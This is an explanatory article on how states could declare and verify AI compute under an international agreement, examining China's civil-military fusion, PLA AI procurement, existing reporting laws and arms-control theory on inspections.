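# Civil-Military Fusion, State-Directed Economies and the Declaration of AI Compute

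## What is a declaration of AI compute, and how would it be checked?

A declaration of AI compute is a state's formal report, under an international agreement, of its AI hardware and the largest computations it runs on that hardware. Proposals to limit or monitor frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) usually begin with such reports, much as arms-control treaties begin with lists of missiles or chemical plants.

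The proposals work only if other members can tell a true report from a false one. Doubts about this center on China, where a policy called civil-military fusion joins civilian and military technology, industry and infrastructure. They extend to other state-directed economies, in which the government owns, finances or instructs the main firms in strategic sectors. The concern is that if the ministry, the army and the cloud company all answer to one authority, nobody inside the country is free to contradict the official figures. This concern also depends on the assumption that companies in market economies leave a fuller public record, which needs its own evidence.

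### Compute, clusters and training runs

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Specialized chips supply most of it. Analysts usually convert stocks of different chips into equivalents of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, so that they can add them up. Engineers network thousands of such chips into a cluster, usually inside one data center, to work on a single task. The largest of these tasks is often a training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

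Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the compute used in a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips in a large run lose time waiting for data from one another. If each delivers 40% of its peak, it contributes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2,900 for nearly three years.

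AI development needs compute, data and algorithms, and only compute is physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues base their case for checking chips on this point in *Verification for International AI Governance*. An algorithm can be copied onto a memory stick, while 29,000 H100s fill a building and draw roughly 30 megawatts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer declaring compute to declaring electricity because electricity has so many other uses.

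Few companies can supply the chips. About 90% of the most advanced ones come from TSMC of Taiwan, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. An inspector could therefore compare a state's declaration with its foreign suppliers' shipments. The comparison is weaker for chips that China makes at home, because the production figures and the declaration would come from the same state.

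### The reference case

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement requiring each to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold California law already uses, and every cluster capable of such a run.

The rule for runs is then a single number, but the rule for clusters also has to specify a period, because any cluster can reach 10^26 FLOP if it works for long enough. With a period of 100 days, the threshold is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The rule also has to specify when separate sites count together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could share one large run across a network. Six such sites would together cross the threshold, though none would alone. Baker and colleagues address this by counting chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity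 controls them. In a state-directed economy, it is unclear under that definition whether two companies with the same state owner are one entity or two.

For each cluster, the form would give the site, the owner and operator, the types and number of chips, the power supply and the purpose. For each run, it would give the developer, the cluster, the dates and the total FLOP. A hypothetical entry might describe a cloud company's site in Inner Mongolia with 50,000 domestic chips, equivalent to 30,000 H100s, on a 50-megawatt supply, which carried out one run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. These figures can be checked against one another. If the form listed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for that run, the entry would have to be false, because 30,000 H100-equivalents running at full peak for 100 days can perform only 2.6 × 10^26.

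Baker and colleagues would ask for much more information about each use, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and code. Because these are a developer's most valuable secrets, they propose technology that lets an inspector run an agreed test and see only the result. They consider ownership and location less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

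The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company supplying the compute confirms the notice before granting access. Two parties then report the same run, which is useful if they are independent enough to contradict each other. The Board also notes that developers can rent data centers in other jurisdictions. A Chinese company's run on a rented cluster in Malaysia would belong on China's list of runs, but the cluster would appear on neither state's list unless the agreement covered third countries.

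### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the agreement covers. Nuclear inspectors use the same two concepts. If inspectors count 60,000 chips at a site and the declaration gives a different number, that entry is incorrect. If every figure is accurate but a second cluster in another province is undeclared, the declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting declared sites, but no number of those visits can prove completeness, because that requires showing that nothing undeclared exists elsewhere.

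Baker and colleagues started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and divided the task into four subgoals:

- Declared uses are accurate, so the cluster really did the work on the form.
- Declared uses follow the rules, for example a required safety test.
- Known clusters have no hidden use beside the declared one.
- No hidden clusters exist.

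Checking accuracy shows whether a declaration is correct, while looking for hidden uses and hidden clusters shows whether it is complete. Rule-following is separate, because a state can honestly declare a forbidden run. The reference case only requires states to declare, so there is little to check under this last subgoal until the parties add a cap or a test.

A state that wants to cheat will target the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole regime by its weakest subgoal. If inspectors would catch a violation of any of three subgoals 90% of the time but find a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, the regime's detection rate is about 30%. Raising the other three rates to 99% would not change that. The rule is approximate because it ignores the different costs of different kinds of cheating, and because a state could spread small violations over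 several subgoals. Baker and colleagues suggest tighter thresholds for each subgoal to guard against this.

Checking for hidden uses of known clusters is largely bookkeeping, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The invented site offers 3 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors confirm 2.5 million of them by repeating samples of the declared work, the remaining half million is far less than the 2.9 million that a 10^26 FLOP run needs. At larger sites, a smaller unexplained share can hide a whole run. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents offers 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so a log with a tenth of them unexplained leaves 3.65 million, enough for a secret run. Repeating the work also requires a data center that both sides trust with each other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

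### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle serve all four subgoals:

- On-chip security features log what a chip computes, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps, which both sides have vetted, compare the traffic between chips with the declared work.
- Analog sensors such as power meters test whether declared uses add up to what the hardware did.
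- Whistleblower programs give staff a protected, non-public way to report violations.
- Interviews let inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence through human, cyber and signals sources.

Satellite images and public records would supplement these. If three layers each have an even chance of catching a violation, all three miss it only one time in eight. That calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", which is a judgment about design. But whistleblowing and interviews both depend on employees who dare to speak, so a government able to punish those employees would weaken both.

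The layers are also at very different stages of development. Staff-based ones need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say the on-chip and off-chip ones will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules on data-center computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware mechanisms that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to outright impossibility. The optimism in this literature comes from a small group of people. Scher is also an author of the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's. Nobody has yet run such a regime between rival states.

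In the reference case, the list of clusters is therefore easier to check than the list of runs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access could start on clusters at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward, because following chips is easier than finding secret buildings. Checking the list of runs depends much more on equipment that engineers still have to build or harden.

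Researchers have given hidden clusters less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus on controlling facilities that are already monitored. A paper from the same year, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), proposes recording everything that passes between a data center's clusters and the outside world. This would help check both declared and undeclared uses of a known site, but the paper leaves undeclared compute out of scope. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of a regime to fail as violations come to need less compute, though how small a cluster could escape notice depends on the detection method.

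### Reporting duties in force

Some governments already require companies to report on large training runs. These rules apply to companies within one jurisdiction and cover much less than the reference case would.

The European Union comes closest. *Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the company knows that it will. By the arithmetic above, 2,900 H100s reach that threshold in 100 days. The Commission may also classify a model that it learns of in other ways, which is a modest safeguard against companies failing to notify it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model normally counts as "general-purpose" and its developer must keep documentation that includes the computing resources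 and energy used. The Commission's AI Office can demand to see this documentation. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, although models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027. The rules apply only to models that a company places on the EU market, so a training run in China or the United States whose product never reaches Europe creates no duty to notify.

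California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an archived copy of the statute, they must publish a safety framework, report on each new model, regularly summarize the risks from internal use, and give notice of serious incidents within 15 days. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts penalties at up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a list of clusters, a count of chips or a run's total FLOP, so someone outside the company may struggle to tell whether a model is covered. The statute does direct a state agency to consider the "external verifiability" of its definitions when it recommends updates by January 2027. Brookings' *What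 is California's AI safety law* reports a related criticism, that a sharp threshold tempts companies to stay just below it. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal government went further in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the start of safety-test reporting under that law, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order, the nearest American precedent for declaring clusters, on January 20, 2025. A series of proposals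 has followed. A June 2026 House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

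As of December 2026, states have no duty to declare compute to one another. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

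## What is civil-military fusion, and how closely does it tie Chinese companies to the army?

Civil-military fusion aims to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on China's civilian economy and to open defense work to companies outside the state's arms conglomerates. The Chinese phrase, *junmin ronghe*, is also translated as "military-civil fusion".

The policy matters for declarations because a cluster that a company lists as commercial might also be used for military work. Whether it is depends on the company's ties to the army. These can include a government shareholding, a Communist Party committee, a sales contract or a shared computing center, but only a shared center necessarily puts military and civilian work on the same chips.

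### How the policy developed

The policy has roots in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's arms makers to produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates the fusion strategy itself to 2007, under President Hu Jintao. By then the government also wanted the armed forces to use civilian technology. Progress was slow. According to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the army kept buying mainly from the established state-owned conglomerates, in some cases because of graft among senior officers.

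Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in March 2015. According to War on the Rocks, he established a central commission to direct it in January 2017 and took charge himself. The provinces then created their own commissions. Kania and Laskai interpret the central commission as a sign that Chinese leaders thought earlier reforms had stalled.

American officials soon began to describe the policy as a threat. In 2020 the Trump administration cited it when barring some Chinese students and restricting investment in companies that support the PLA. By then the phrase was disappearing from official Chinese speech. The premier's work report had included it every year since 2014 but left it out in 2020, according to Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* The recommendations for the next five-year plan referred instead to "unity between the PLA and the people",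 according to Defense One (2021). The outline of the current plan, issued in March 2026, does not mention fusion either.

Beijing continued to pursue this aim under different wording. Xi had spoken of an "integrated national strategic system" since 2017. In *National Strategic Integration*, Cheung (2023) counted mentions of the term in leading Chinese media and on the defense ministry's website. They averaged fewer than 20 a year from 2017 to 2021, then reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The fusion commission also oversees this program. Cheung considers it broader than fusion because it also covers strategic reserves, infrastructure and preparation for war, and thinks Beijing kept quiet about it to avoid foreign attention.

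*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, gives evidence that the older institutions also survived. The Party's charter still listed fusion after its 2022 revision, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still working in 2025. A Qingdao laboratory founded by a civilian institute and the navy's submarine academy removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its research. These examples don't show how many companies take part, but they do mean that, since about 2019, a company's silence about fusion has been poor evidence that it isn't involved.

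### Six kinds of tie

State ownership is the most visible tie. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense conglomerate, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. One of its institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million army contract for a big-data information system. In December 2022, the United States put that institute on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. Officials cited its role in developing and acquiring AI chips for military modernization. A computing cluster at the institute would have an obvious military connection. State ownership alone is weaker evidence, since the state also owns China Telecom and China Mobile, whose data centers serve vast numbers of ordinary customers.

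Party committees extend political influence into private companies, including cloud providers such as Alibaba, and give officials a channel for instructions. But the CNAS paper reviews research which found that even state-owned companies do not always follow Party orders, and that those that do often comply only symbolically. When the central bank asked Alibaba and Tencent for user data to build a credit-scoring system, both initially refused.

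The state buys influence more directly through investment funds. Between 2015 and early 2021, the government and its partners set up more than 35 funds for fusion, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion, though Kania and Laskai warn that some claimed more money than they raised. One national fund has "military-civil fusion" in its Chinese name. The Wire China (2024) found 18 companies that had deleted those characters, or replaced them with asterisks, when they listed the fund among their investors in shareholder reports. Provincial governments have also invested in companies that sell to the army. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi, won six AI-related army contracts in 2023 and 2024, and sold an armed drone to the PLA Rocket Force.

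Some state investors also take board seats. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is among China's largest buyers of AI chips. The investor had links to the internet regulator, so the seat is better evidence of political supervision than of military use.

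Of the ties between Chinese companies and the army, American officials have stressed legal duties most. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In 2019 and 2020 Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further and said Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai found no statute that makes participation in fusion compulsory. A draft law to promote fusion had made little progress by 2020, and the Party charter only lists fusion among other strategies. *The Staged Death* still describes fusion as a requirement but doesn't name a law that imposes it.

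The legal dispute may matter less than it appears to. Kania and Laskai accept that the Chinese state can compel a company to hand over a technology without a law, but they think the state relies much more on incentives. They also describe how companies delay, as when Didi, a ride-hailing company, gave regulators its user data as paper printouts, which were harder to use than digital files. A cloud company might delay a military request in the same way, but would have little chance of defeating it in court or in the press.

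The fifth tie, procurement, is purely commercial. Reuters (2025) reviewed tenders and patents and found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei's AI chips. The army also buys tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and private firms have been ahead of state-owned ones in supplying them, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can run the models on the army's own computers, and military use of them is not evidence that the army uses DeepSeek's clusters.

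Shared laboratories and computing centers come closest to what a declaration of AI compute would need to reveal. Kania and Laskai cite reports that Baidu and CETC had a joint laboratory for using AI in military command and control, and that Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centers meant to promote fusion. In Tianjin, where the local government has promoted AI and high-performance computing, a fusion center for AI works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Kania and Laskai do not report how many chips any of these projects used or how the partners divided the time on them.

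### Evidence from army contracts

The best data on the scale of these ties come from procurement notices. McFaul and his CSET colleagues collected 2,857 notices, published from January 2023 to December 2024, in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They selected the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The category was broad, covering drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models.

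1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The team credited subsidiaries' contracts to any parent organization named on the subsidiaries' websites. It then studied the 338 organizations that won two or more contracts and sorted them into three groups.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
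| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of state-owned companies was calculated by subtraction, and their number of contracts was estimated from the published averages. Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72% of these suppliers and won nearly half of the contracts, but received only about a quarter of the money. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense links. The only company without reported state ownership to win 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among iFlytek Digital's ultimate owners afterward.

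Universities' military ties can easily escape notice. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities that have long worked closely with the PLA, won 114 contracts between them. Outside that group, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates adversarial virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defense links rated "low risk", won five.

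McFaul and colleagues could not see classified contracts, so their figures almost certainly understate the army's purchases. They also grouped companies by what the companies report about themselves, and they expect that many of the 243 have indirect or hidden ties to the state. However, the study shows which companies sell AI products to the army, and a company can do that without sharing a cluster with the army.

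The contract values also suggest that most of these contracts had little to do with large-scale training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, the 2.9 million chip-days in a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million. The average contract with a company outside state ownership would pay for about 0.1% of that. Even the $535.5 million total for all notices that gave a price would pay for fewer than four such runs, and that money also bought many other things. The army's requests for proposals have a similar emphasis. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found thousands of requests from the same two years for applications such as decision support, sensor enhancement and data fusion. The army could still train large models on its own clusters or through secret contracts, and neither study would detect this.

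### The Pentagon's list

The United States government lists the companies it considers too close to the PLA. A law passed for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish this list of "Chinese military companies" every year through 2030, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Alibaba and Baidu were among them. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) gives the new total as 188 companies.

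The list is a poor guide to which companies share computing clusters with the army. Its legal definition includes "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defense industry, and a company can qualify through research links with a government ministry, without doing any computing for the army. The list also covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so a company that isn't on it may still have military ties. The Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they no longer met the U.S. operations requirement, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

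Alibaba disputes its listing, arguing that its business is commercial and has no connection to the Chinese military (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). It won a ruling in October on a related rule that penalized Pentagon contractors for using the same lobbying firms as listed companies (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

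### How far fusion has progressed

Kania and Laskai argued in 2021 that fusion remained "primarily aspirational". They described it as an attempt to fix a weakness in China's defense industry, where state-owned conglomerates dominated and had little contact with the most innovative private companies. They cited a Chinese estimate that only 2% of private high-tech companies did defense work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. Licenses and secrecy requirements kept many others out, and commercial customers often paid better.

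When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licenses needed to participate fully in fusion. Officials could make exceptions, but Chinese analysts regarded purely domestic funding as an important qualification for sensitive work. Alibaba and Baidu, which are among the companies with the largest clusters, both have foreign shareholders and an interest in foreign markets. This gives them a commercial reason to keep the army at a distance, or at least to keep any cooperation quiet.

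The CSET data are newer and show more participation than this account suggests. Companies not owned by the state won 61% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%, though the comparison is uncertain because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. A 2% participation rate is also compatible with hundreds of private army suppliers, since China has several hundred thousand officially recognized high-tech companies. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion policy caused the pattern, and they say private firms still face high barriers, especially in major weapons.

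Kania's emphasis later changed. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy and expected it to have particular effects in new fields such as AI. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which had criticized claims that fusion was complete. The evidence suggests that many more civilian organizations sell AI to the army now than a decade ago, but that most Chinese technology companies still do not.

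### American practice

China's planners partly modeled civil-military fusion on the United States. According to Kania and Laskai, Chinese scholars also use the word "fusion" for American links between civilian industry and defense, and think fusion has gone furthest in the United States. The Chinese military organized technology competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also set up a group in Shenzhen to find useful commercial technology, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon Valley.

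American AI companies and cloud providers work openly for the military. Amazon and Microsoft fought over JEDI, a cloud contract that the Pentagon canceled in 2021. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a successor, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for work at every level of classification. In mid-2025 it awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined ceiling of those four contracts exceeds the total published value of all the Chinese notices in the CSET study, although the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese total leaves out secret work.

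An agreement covering compute would therefore have to deal with military use on both sides. American cloud companies run classified work in data centers separate from their public services, which should make it easier to list the two separately. But the US government probably wouldn't let Chinese inspectors into the classified data centers, and the same companies would own both kinds.

The clearest difference between the United States and China is in a company's freedom to refuse the government. War on the Rocks contrasts voluntary participation by American companies with China's centralized direction. After employees protested, Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and it went on competing for other defense work. Kania and Laskai argue that an American company can also turn to the courts or the press more easily than a Chinese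 one.

### Which clusters the army probably shares

The army most probably shares clusters that belong to its established suppliers, including the defense conglomerates, the Seven Sons and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that regularly win army contracts. These suppliers already do both civilian and military research, so separate machines for each would be an extra expense. The army most probably also shares local computing centers that officials built to promote fusion. No public source shows how many of these sites are large enough to train a frontier model.

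The evidence is more mixed for companies such as iFlytek and universities such as Tsinghua. They do military projects alongside much larger civilian programs, and the military work might run on their main cluster, on rented chips or on the army's own hardware. State-owned telecom companies and public computing centers are also uncertain cases, because they rent capacity to many customers. An accurate declaration of such a site could list its owner and chips but give little idea of who was using them.

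Regular sharing with the army is less likely at the largest commercial training clusters, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Their owners need the chips for their own models, some have foreign investors to consider, and the army can obtain many of the models without access to the clusters. Alibaba's reported support for fusion data centers raises some doubt, but it does not show that the army uses the company's main training sites. Clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad are the least likely to host sensitive army work, because a foreign operator controls the building and the hardware.

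These judgments apply to peacetime. According to Cheung, a central purpose of Xi's newer program is to ensure that the armed forces can draw on national infrastructure in a war. In a crisis, the government could order a private company to give the army priority on a cluster that had never run a military task.

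## Why might blurred lines between state, army and business make declarations unreliable?

The case against trusting declarations from a state-directed economy consists of four claims, each building on the one before:

1. When the state, the army and companies share owners, funds and facilities, it is unclear who has to declare a cluster.
2. A commercial cluster can take on military work without looking any different.
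3. The company, its regulator and the courts answer to one authority, so nobody inside the country can contradict a false report.
4. Inspecting a cluster that does both kinds of work would expose military secrets, so the state refuses access.

These claims mix three different failures. A state may know about a cluster and deliberately leave it off the form. It may not know about the cluster, because a company or local government has hidden it from the central government. Or the form may be accurate and complete, but outsiders may be unable to check it. Sanctions might persuade a government that is withholding information to disclose it, but they do little for a government that does not know, which needs better records, or for an honest one that has no safe way to prove its honesty.

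### Who has to declare a shared cluster

Suppose a state-owned telecom company owns a data center in which a city government has paid for 35,000 H100-equivalents. A private AI company rents 20,000 of them and a military university uses the other 15,000. If each user reports only its own share, neither reaches the reference case's threshold of about 29,000, so the cluster goes undeclared even though no one has lied.

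A carefully drafted agreement could prevent most of this by making whoever operates a building responsible for declaring every chip inside it. A centralized government could then order every operator, state-owned or private, to report, and punish those that did not. The US government would find this harder, since its own order requiring reports of large clusters was in force for less than 15 months.

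However, a state might sign a false declaration in good faith, because an order from the capital does not guarantee accurate replies. During China's air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials who want a prestigious AI company to stay might under-report its clusters for similar reasons. A company that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export rules would also have a reason to omit them from a list that Washington will read.

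### Military work on a commercial cluster

A chip does the same arithmetic for a drone simulator as for a shopping assistant. A data centre's building, cooling and power supply also stay the same when the army becomes a customer, so a satellite image would not show the change.

How much these blurred lines matter depends on what the agreement covers. The reference case applies to every cluster above the threshold, whoever uses it. If an army used a company's cluster, the entry for the cluster's purpose would be wrong, but the entry for its chips would still be right. The list of runs would be incomplete only if the army trained something above 10^26 FLOP and nobody reported it. The problem is much worse if the agreement exempts military compute, because either side could then avoid declaring a cluster by calling it military. An agreement without exemptions avoids that problem but requires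 both armies to declare their own machines.

American cloud companies also work for the Pentagon, and Chinese researchers watch such ties. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has pointed to an American memorandum that called for more intelligence-sharing between government agencies and AI companies. The memorandum concerned defensive coordination, which does not necessarily involve running military work on a company's chips, but Chinese analysts could interpret it much as American analysts interpret a Chinese company's joint laboratory.

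### Who could contradict a false report

In the United States, courts, companies, researchers, journalists and local communities often disagree publicly over AI policy, according to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. In China, state mandates and regulatory agencies shape policy, and the government suppresses dissent. The article is about rulemaking, but the people who argue over rules are often the ones who could expose a false declaration.

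This is a real difference for commercial clusters, but a smaller one for classified clusters, because American staff with security clearances risk prosecution if they reveal what they know. Freedom to speak also helps only if the speaker knows the relevant facts. A journalist can find a data center through its planning documents but usually can't learn how much compute a training run used.

Proposals for checking declarations have paid little attention to this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their survey of methods does not cover how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does address the problem. Each of the two countries would run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence agencies, alongside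 a shared technical body. Both efforts would receive the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The draft also provides for challenge inspections and whistleblower protection, though according to its commentary, a further agreement may be needed before AI whistleblowers legally count as persecuted.

In such a regime, outsiders can dispute the state's declarations, a check that the Chinese system itself lacks. Access to the sites therefore matters much more, but a state whose clusters mix military and civilian work has the most reason to refuse it.

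### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer the best-known explanation of such refusals. They argue that states seldom agree not to arm, even though they could save enormous sums by doing so, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance can also see things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

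Their model has two states. One decides in each period whether to arm secretly, and the other watches and can punish cheating by ending the deal. If the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance that an attempt succeeds (λ) times the gain from being newly armed rather than punished (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left side is the expected penalty. A cheater loses the value that the deal creates (S) if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the watcher detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ slightly discounts the next period.

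Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, G is 50, k is 1, S is 12 and δ is close to 1. The temptation to cheat is then 9. If satellites and spies detect 30% of attempts, the expected penalty is about 5.3, so a state gains by cheating. The deal can hold only if they detect at least about 69%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Inspectors could raise detection to the level the watching state needs, but that state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or race than keep the deal. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for 50% detection, and the watching state needs 69%, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between detection and security, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

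The conflict is worse when other secrets lie near what inspectors want to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the relevant sites, with a country where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspections harm the second country's security much more. A Chinese cluster that serves both a cloud company and a military institute falls between these two cases, and each military customer moves it closer to the second. Fusion can therefore make inspections harder to accept even if the declaration is entirely true.

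Iraq is their starkest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whose government the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion.

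This weakens a common reply to the fourth claim, that a state reveals that it is cheating when it refuses access. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of cheating, and a cheater would refuse an inspection 95% of the time. If honest states refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 70%. If honest states with secrets to protect refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises it only to about 25%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a refusal is stronger evidence of cheating at an ordinary commercial site than at one the army is known to use.

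Open societies also refuse intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower terms. Under the approach that led to it, inspectors would have access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

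Coe and Vaynman's cases between the world wars suggest another reason why the list of clusters would be easier to check than the list of runs. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build. They could not agree on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production. A large cluster is like a battleship because it takes a long time to build and is hard to hide completely, while the runs on it are like the output of an aircraft factory, which can quickly change from civilian to military. A state might therefore confirm much of the list of clusters by national technical means, but checking the list of runs would need the kind of access that states refuse.

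The theory leaves out whether the two sides want an agreement. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, puts that question ahead of verification. Vaynman's later work also gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of her 2026 book, uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

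### Telling military and civilian uses apart

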